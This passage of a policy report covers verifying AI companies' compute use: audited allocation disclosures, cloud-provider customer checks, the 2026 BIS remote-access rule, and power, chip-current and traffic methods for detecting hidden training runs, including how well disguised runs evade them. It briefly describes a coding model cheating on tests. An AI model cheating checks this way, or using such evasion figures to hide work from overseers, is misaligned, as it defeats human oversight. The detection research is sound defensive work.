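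Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to a place where a false statement carries real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. The SB 53 framework may be a weak place for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a different one "for real".

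### Why other limits need the same records

Lifland argues that almost any enforceable limit on AI research requires an account of how a company uses its compute, even if the limit has nothing to do with compute, because the company could break the limit on machines that the auditors can't see. The auditors therefore have to establish that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other compute.

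Suppose a company agrees to wait three months before using a new model in its own research. To verify this, an auditor has to separate the company's internal jobs from its customers' jobs, confirm that none of the internal jobs runs the new model, and account for the rest of the company's compute. These checks are most of the work needed for a compute allocation disclosure.

Rules about safeguards also require checking what a company's computing power is used for. A government might require companies to monitor their AI agents and forbid large training runs at any company that doesn't. Someone would have to verify that no data center belonging to such a company is running one. The only exception Lifland makes to this need for verification is for extreme measures, such as switching the chips off.

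The argument is weakest for a simple ban on very large training runs. An auditor might be able to check such a ban by looking for huge numbers of chips working on one job, without classifying everything else. Lifland answers that delaying training runs would do much less good than slowing research as a whole. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the company could apply them all at once when the delay ended. Lifland calls this stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and adds that China could steal it. If algorithms improve about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a company that resumed training after a year would get as much from one chip as it used to get from six.

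This is a good argument for giving an auditor the full account, but a weaker one for publishing it. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, and reports only medium confidence in the overall argument. The argument also applies mainly to limits that companies have a reason to break. A government that only wanted a rough idea of how fast research was moving could learn a lot from honest, unaudited figures.

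### Capabilities or safety?

The hardest part of the method is deciding what counts as capabilities research, because some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a coding model might cheat on its tests by writing code that passes a check without solving the problem. Training it to stop is safety research, because people can't rely on a model that cheats. But a model that can no longer cheat has to learn to solve the problem, so the company also gets a better coding model to sell and to use in its own research.

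Dean and Larsen would count the team's compute as capabilities research, because that category covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. If the team had built a monitor that flags cheating by finished models, and nobody used the flags in training, the case for counting its compute as safety research would be much stronger.

A drawback of a strict definition is that, under a cap on capabilities research, the team that works on cheating would have to compete for compute with colleagues building the next model, and the company might well favor the next model.

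In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They also want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one because it would let companies use their remaining compute for safety and let outsiders keep their access to the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping its exemptions for safety research, product development, or both. They would also mostly ignore work that uses little compute, which would spare auditors many small disputes.

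The choice of definition affects how to read published figures. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the compute for research driven by AI. In Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, non-capabilities work is also about 6 percent of research compute (4 out of 68). These two 6 percent figures may not be comparable, because an auditor with a strict definition might count some of Anthropic's safety projects as capabilities work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called its estimates conservative and warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people's expertise.

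### How much error an audit would leave

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Dean and Larsen, however, think the basic version of their own method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure.

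Whether 6 percent is accurate enough depends on how tight the limit is. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily distinguish the two examples in the table, where capabilities take 66 and 20 percent. But a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26 percent for capabilities, almost a third more. Under the 15 percent cap that Dean and Larsen also consider, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the limit.

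Those numbers might overstate the practical damage. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls less far behind than one might expect. By the same reasoning, a company that exceeded its cap by a third would gain only a modest lead. Rivals might still abandon an agreement if they suspected one another of cheating by that much.

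The 6 percent is also only an estimate, since nobody has yet run such an audit on a company with a strong motive to mislead it. Dean and Larsen expect some risks to remain in any case: executives could lie, staff could skew their classifications without outright lying, and employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They recommend that companies state in each report that they have not done the specific things that worry auditors most. They also expect liability to help, because a chief executive and board responsible for the figures will want their own staff to check them first.

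### Cost, secrecy and independence

Part of the work of logging and classifying a large AI company's jobs is already routine, because compute providers record chip-hours for billing. The number of jobs could make the rest expensive, but Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents suggests that software can do most of the reading. According to Mint, the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at only about 50 of them. The comparison is only rough, because sorting jobs by purpose differs from spotting dangerous actions. Automated classification would also rely on AI to judge the work of other AI systems, which Anthropic lists as a risk.

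People at the companies worry more about secrecy. Rivals could learn from a breakdown of compute how much a company is investing in its next model, and they could learn more from descriptions of sampled projects. Fist and colleagues consider these concerns manageable because, they argue, the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general technical facts, and the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. Even so, they want companies to share this information voluntarily and oppose a law requiring it. Outsiders also have rough figures already. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for inference, including compute they rent.

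When METR reviewed Anthropic, it saw both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Supporters of pacing can't easily dismiss the second reason, because they don't want to help others go faster either. Percentages like those in the table would reveal much less than an explanation of what caused the speedup, so a company could publish the percentages and give the explanation only to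 its auditor.

Some customers pay for a service under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log would include the number of tokens but no transcript, which would protect their privacy but give the auditor less evidence.

The auditor METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access and free use of their models. That makes it hard for an evaluator to risk a dispute with a company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for audits, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report from October 2026. The report also says that OpenAI had just fired three employees. Two believed this was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI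 said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Supporters can point out that METR published an unwelcome finding about a company that had invited it in. To make auditors less dependent on companies' goodwill, Lifland wants governments to support the audits, and Dean and Larsen want legal penalties for false reports. Mowshowitz favors audits but doubts that they will have much force until someone settles who the auditors are and who decides whether a company's report is good enough. He also writes that the companies have not given embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company) the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property and partly because such access is expensive.

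### Who has adopted the idea

As of early December 2026, no government requires companies to disclose how they allocate compute, and no company publishes audited figures. Anthropic came closest in September, when it published its one-week figures as part of a set of measurements that it plans to repeat. It said that evaluators from several outside organizations would monitor the measurements from inside the company. The safety share it published is much less information than Dean and Larsen ask for, since it covers only research and development and follows no standard method. Anthropic has encouraged other companies to publish similar figures, but these would be hard to compare until the companies agree on definitions.

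Companies that agree to slow down together may violate American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight advises such companies to involve the government and notes that new legislation may be needed to protect them. A company that publishes its own figures without such an agreement probably faces less antitrust risk.

The closest bills in Congress cover risks and incidents rather than compute. One is the FRONTIER Act. Another is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which according to Fist and colleagues would require reports about internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research. Officials would learn from such a report that a company had such a model, but not how much of its compute the company had devoted to it.

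## Making cloud providers and chip suppliers identify their customers

Under laws on large training runs, developers report the figures themselves. When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also keeps records for billing. The provider has less reason than the developer to misreport the numbers, because a false report to the government would contradict its own invoices. It can also report customers that are unaware of the reporting rule or choose to ignore it.

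A provider knows at least the name on the account, how the customer pays, and how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure how much data moves between the chips. A provider would notice a customer doing a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, because that takes 10,000 H100s about 53 days, or about 12.7 million chip-hours, and costs about $25 million at $2 per chip-hour.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such records are probably enough to show whether a job is training a model or running one (inference), and how much compute it has used. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks while they constantly exchange data. Chips running inference usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with customer demand. The records don't show what data the customer is training on or whether it has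 run a particular safety test. To learn that, a provider would need the customer's code and data. With more research, "confidential computing" services might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

A cloud provider is a weaker check on a developer when the two are closely tied. Meta trains models in its own data centers, so there is no separate provider to ask for information. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties whether a company uses its machines itself or rents them to paying customers. That would close a loophole, but the company under review would still be reporting its own numbers.

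### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. A provider can secure a developer's models and data against theft. It can keep records of who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to a real person or company after an incident. It can verify a customer's identity or check whether a training run crossed a compute threshold, and it can enforce the rules by refusing or cutting off customers that break them. Reporting is separate from record keeping, because a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when a law requires it. Whether a provider that monitors customers on official orders becomes an agent of the government is a question for constitutional law.

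Governments already use other private companies in this way. Airlines keep records on passengers, verify their identities and deny boarding to some of them, and banks do much the same for financial transactions. The law also already requires cloud companies to report images of child sexual abuse.

A mistake does far more harm in some of these roles than in others. A provider can correct a wrong record later, but if it wrongly cuts off a customer in the middle of training on 10,000 H100s, chips that rent for about $480,000 a day sit idle until the dispute is resolved. Providers also need a rule to enforce, and no American law requires a license to train a model. For now, the customers they must turn away are mostly those barred by sanctions or export controls.

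### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. The proposal on developers' quarterly notices was separate and followed in September.

Each provider would have run a customer identification program, similar to a bank's know-your-customer checks. It would first have had to find out whether each customer was foreign, which in practice means asking every customer. For each foreign customer, it would have collected a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the service. It would also have had to identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled the account. Providers would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

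The second duty would have required a provider to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's business with it could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's details and security practices, the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and end dates. President Biden's executive order 14110 provisionally defined such a model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Unlike a quarterly notice, a report within 15 days could often have arrived while such a run was still going.

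Heim and colleagues wanted the department to include domestic customers at the frontier too, since an American developer can cause an accident as easily as a foreign one. Others thought the proposal already went too far, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that objected on privacy grounds.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021. That order stayed in place, but cloud companies don't have to check identities under it until the department issues a final rule.

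### From selling chips to renting them

The next attempt used export controls. In October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting chips. According to the National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

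In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. License applicants had to list remote users who were in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were, and describe how the buyer would check its own customers. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), BIS issued guidance in May that a Chinese company's offshore subsidiary needs a license for advanced chips, just as its parent does.

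In November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19 while the public could still comment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

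### Who counts as a customer

A company now needs a license to export advanced chips or servers, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold.

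A restricted company is one with its headquarters in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo, or one whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts. BIS expects broader checks that cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people in those countries. According to the preamble, this should stop companies from avoiding the restrictions through restructurings or spinoffs, although shell companies and resellers can still hide an owner.

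The rule also covers some customers' customers. According to the preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to an Australian startup, which uses them to run a model for a Chinese retailer. The data center may need a license even though nobody in China is renting the chips.

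A customer can't stay under the limit by splitting work between "linked data centers", because the rule adds up access across them. These are data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a physical or digital network. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has access to about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit, though neither site is close to it alone. A large cloud company may link sites on several continents, so it would have to count a customer's access across much of its network.

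Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not make clear whether to combine the computing power that unrelated Chinese customers rent from the same data center. For example, five companies that each rent 200 H100s have about 3.2 million TPP each and 15.8 million together. If the limit applies to each company separately, a provider could serve any number of small Chinese customers without a license. If it applies to their combined total, the provider could lose its right to serve the first three when it signs the fourth.

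### What the seller must ask, and what the government receives

A seller can't avoid the license requirement by asking no questions. It has to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers and be able to show that information to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. A data center that says nothing may therefore be unable to buy chips, whereas in most reporting systems the government has to prove its case against a company that says nothing.

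The rule creates several kinds of record, but BIS automatically receives only some of them.

| Record | Who provides it | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, including ownership | The data center, to its chip supplier | When BIS asks the supplier |
| License application | The exporter, or the data center if it already has the chips | Before the sale or the restricted service |
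| Filing for the recommender exception | The supplier | When the supplier relies on the exception |
| Monthly report | The exporter, for certain sales in five countries | By the first business day of the next month |

A different part of the rule requires the monthly reports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them; Holland & Knight also lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. For the five countries, exporters don't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report each month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must include: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product,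 its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will help BIS track where chips go, which matters for catching smugglers, but they don't cover how the chips are used after they arrive.

The rule makes data centers learn a great deal about their customers, but no one has to report the start of a training run, and the rule doesn't create a customer register at BIS. An official who wants to know which Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia has to check license applications or ask suppliers for their files.

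The exception for "commercial recommender systems" covers software that ranks or suggests products and content, such as the systems behind online shops and social media feeds. The customer must use the chips "exclusively" for this purpose, and a system that generates new text, images or code does not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. Exclusive use will be hard to verify because the same chips can train a recommender one week and a language model the next. Heim and colleagues expect providers to distinguish training from inference, but not one kind of model from another.

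The exception may also conflict with the rest of the rule. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, notes that, according to the preamble, data centers serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a license. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### What 758 chips can do

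At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. The time they would need for a training run is

time = total operations ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second)

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | about 13 months |
| California and New York threshold | 10²⁶ | about 10½ years |

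A developer that wanted to train a frontier model quickly would not do it this way. A cluster would need about 133 times as many H100s to reach the threshold in the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal. If BIS only wanted to find Chinese companies training the very largest models, it could have set the trigger much higher and spared many data centers the work.

The low number makes sense if the aim is to limit how much American computing power Chinese companies can use for any purpose. With 758 H100s, a company could run thousands of small experiments, fine-tune existing models, or, at 10 percent of the chips' rated speed, serve a model like DeepSeek's V3 at around a million tokens a second. The trigger is access to chips, so it applies equally to all these uses. Better algorithms also don't immediately defeat it. A developer that learns to train the same model with a sixth of the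 compute can drop below a threshold on the size of a run, but its provider still needs a license if the developer keeps renting 800 chips.

Earlier American rules were looser. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new trigger. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one formally rescinds it. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt, judging by the power use of Colossus 1.

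As chips improve, fewer are needed to exceed the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips exceed it, or 223 B300s. Four of the newest racks, with 72 B300s each, are enough. It takes 758 H100s, which rent for about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each, so a provider can exceed the limit with one mid-sized customer.

The rule still leaves a large gap because, as the National Law Review notes, it doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States, whose chips haven't been exported. If a Chinese company wants to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia, its provider needs a license, but the rule wouldn't stop it from renting the same number in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify that customer, but to report its work only if it was training a very large model.

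### Does export law cover a rented chip?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the company receives only the results of the calculations. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

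Under the BIS rule, a data center that switches its chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one has made a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. The operator then needs a license, even if it took no part in the original import. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

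The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle the question by extending export controls to cloud access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the current controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed the change. An opponent in court would certainly cite that support. BIS could answer that an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has.

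BIS has a stronger legal case when a seller ships new chips to a data center that the seller knows will serve Chinese companies, because the chips cross a border and export law has long allowed limits based on the buyer's intended use. Its case is weaker when a data center already owns lawfully purchased chips and signs a new Chinese customer. A court could uphold the rule for new shipments but reject it for chips already in place, which would exclude much of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent today.

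BIS now reads its 2023 rule as having always covered data centers where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. This test is separate from the 12 million TPP trigger. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data center, it has less than 5 million TPP but 60 percent of the chips, so the older rule would apply. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review treats this reading as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies in the region. The example in BIS's older text suggests a narrower reading, because it describes a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad rather than a Chinese customer of someone else's cloud, though the rule may cover more than its example.

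### The work for data centers

A data center that already supplied restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing power had 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will review applications case by case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, operators must have the license by the deadline, so one that applies promptly could still miss it if BIS is slow. The rule doesn't define "significant volume," though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million trigger.

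Afterward, the operator needs a running total of the TPP that its restricted customers can use across all its linked sites. Cloud companies bill by the hour and move jobs between machines, so even measuring this may require new software. The operator also has to know who owns each customer and, for some, whom it serves, but existing contracts often give the operator no right to ask. Katten suggests new clauses that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit, suspend or drop a customer. The firm also advises banks that finance data centers to check for export-control problems before lending.

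In its January rule, BIS estimated that submitting a license application takes about 30 minutes. That may be a fair estimate for filling in the form, but most of the work is gathering the information beforehand.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the cost falls on companies that rent out millions of dollars' worth of chips to a single customer, and that banks run similar checks for far smaller sums. Katten notes that data centers in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a license. An operator with no Chinese business mainly has to document this well enough to satisfy its suppliers.

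For the others, the cheapest way to comply may be to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, much as a bank that fears a penalty may close an account instead of investigating it. Some harmless customers would then lose their service. A determined customer could move to a provider that asks fewer questions or uses Chinese chips, and American officials would have little chance of seeing its records. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI work would move to places with weaker rules unless many countries took part in oversight through providers.

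## Checking reports against power, network and chip evidence

When a company trains on its own machines, the government has only the company's figures. To check them, officials need evidence the company doesn't write itself, such as the electricity a data center draws, the data that crosses its boundary, or what employees tell an inspector. Researchers tested several such checks in 2026, mostly on single chips or in simulations, and none on a frontier training run in a working data center.

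### Declared and undeclared runs

Confirming that a company described a declared run truthfully is the easier task. Suppose a developer reports the run from the earlier example: 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s over 53 days. An inspector can count the chips and check that the site's electricity use matches the report. At Colossus 1's rate of about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the run should draw about 14 megawatts and use about 18 gigawatt-hours in total.

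The inspector can also repeat part of the work. If the developer saves copies of the model during training, the inspector can pick two consecutive copies, resume training from the first with the declared code and data, and check that the result closely matches the second. Repeating 1 percent of the example run would take about 127,000 chip-hours, or a little over five days on 1,000 H100s.

Finding an undeclared run is harder than checking a declared one, because there is no claim to test. A developer's report may be accurate in every detail while a second run takes place elsewhere, or on the same chips at other times.

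Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this harder task in two: accounting for everything that happens at known data centers, and establishing that there are no unknown ones. A company that wants to break a rule will look for the weakest check, so careful verification of declared runs achieves little if nobody looks for hidden sites. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

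- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of the work
- taps on the cables that connect the chips
- sensors that measure physical signals, such as power
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A smaller job could fall within a sensor's margin of error, and might involve too few people for anyone to report it. They expect that companies or states could get around the three technical methods until engineers develop and test them much further. The three methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. An audit of a company's job logs would complement all six, since the logs can show what a job was for but not whether the company left out some of its chips.

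### What a power meter can reveal

Every operation uses energy, so a data center's electricity use limits how much computing it can have done. The limit is loose, however, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how loose. They start from a simple sum:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

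Overhead is the power the equipment draws without computing. The inspector can read the total from a meter and knows the declared number of operations, but has to estimate the rest.

On an A100, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the variation came from the number format. If the inspector can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. That is still a factor of two, so the same meter reading could come from an accurately reported run with higher-energy operations, or from a run with lower-energy operations plus some hidden work.

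In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips are faster in some formats than in others.) This is an upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, which include re-running the declared work.

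At full speed, the example cluster of 10,000 H100s could do 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 53 days. If the same ratios held for it, a limit of 1.16 would leave room for 5.3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, about five times the European threshold. A limit of 0.059 would leave room for 2.7 × 10²⁴, a little less than DeepSeek V3's training took. Checking the declared run closely therefore also helps detect undeclared ones, because it narrows the estimate of how much of the energy went to declared work.

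A meter that takes frequent readings can also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips all calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

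Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. The rhythm drifts in practice, for example when one overheating chip slows all the others, so they borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They simulated five-minute power readings from data centers with a large training run and from similar ones serving customers instead, 200 of each. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96 percent of the runs that operators did not try to hide. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

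A simple meter will do, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Hourly electricity records would be useless for detection, though an inspector could still use them to estimate total energy use.

In 43 of 46 tests of deliberate concealment, the detector caught at least 95 percent of five-minute traces, but in the hardest case it caught only 27 percent. Detection improved with longer observation. Against the strongest concealment, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, the detector caught 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

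All these figures come from a model of a data center. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of serving customers and have not checked it against real power readings. Permitted fine-tuning also has a regular rhythm, and in a real data center some harmless work may too, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions or running servers that only process customers' prompts.

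Nor does the rhythm reveal the size of a run, which an inspector would still have to estimate from hardware records.

### Measuring current at the chip

A probe around the cable that powers a single chip gives a much more detailed signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second from one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

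They then made 680 recordings in which they disguised training in four ways. After they improved the detector, it caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases and between 48 and 88 percent in the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate in the fourth case to at least 98 percent.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a different approach that doesn't require examples of forbidden work. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does only the work its operator has declared. Software learns that pattern and raises an alarm when the current departs from it.

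Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the recordings included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm result is less impressive than the detection result, because the chip sat idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm during the inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many, because 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone.

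The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would quickly notice that mistake. Another setup fault was more dangerous, because the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training work. They would also need recordings from several days, because when Kimpson used a recording from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

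An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor raised alarms almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Such a monitor may suit an agreement that requires companies to declare everything their chips do, but it would cause repeated disputes under a law that covers only large training runs.

Chips also have built-in sensors, so an inspector doesn't need to install any equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard readings that the chip outputs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None contains the customer's code, data or model. In 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, software using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged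 about 3 percent of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the disguised workloads that were hardest to classify.

Whether an inspector can trust these readings depends on who controls the machine. A cloud company that checks a customer can collect the readings itself. If the government is checking the cloud company, the readings pass through software that the company controls, so the chip would need protection against false reports. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that inspectors will often get such close access to the chips, so they worked on meters for a whole facility.

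In April 2026, Ansari pointed out that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. These studies also begin to fill that gap, but two of them used a single H200 each, so nobody yet knows how well their results carry over to a data center with thousands of chips.

### Traffic fingerprints and signed chip records

Power use can't reveal which model a company trained or what data it used. Two further methods could, though both are still mostly proposals.

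One way to check a report is to examine the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would compute a fingerprint, or hash, of all this data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but an auditor can't reconstruct the data from it.

The auditor would receive only the hashes, while the company stored the original data. Later, the auditor would choose some hashes at random and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced that data. Only the result would go to the auditor, so the company's models and its customers' messages would stay private. Both sides could watch the hashes pass along an optical cable, so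 neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

Random checks work here as they do for the projects sampled in a compute allocation disclosure. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of traffic.

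The device is meant to stop the company from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the data center without leaving a record. It would not detect the run while it was under way. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 40 megabits a second could still leave a very large site unnoticed, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. The design also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way for data to get in or out, which someone would have to verify by inspecting the site. So far there is only a design and a small software simulation. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

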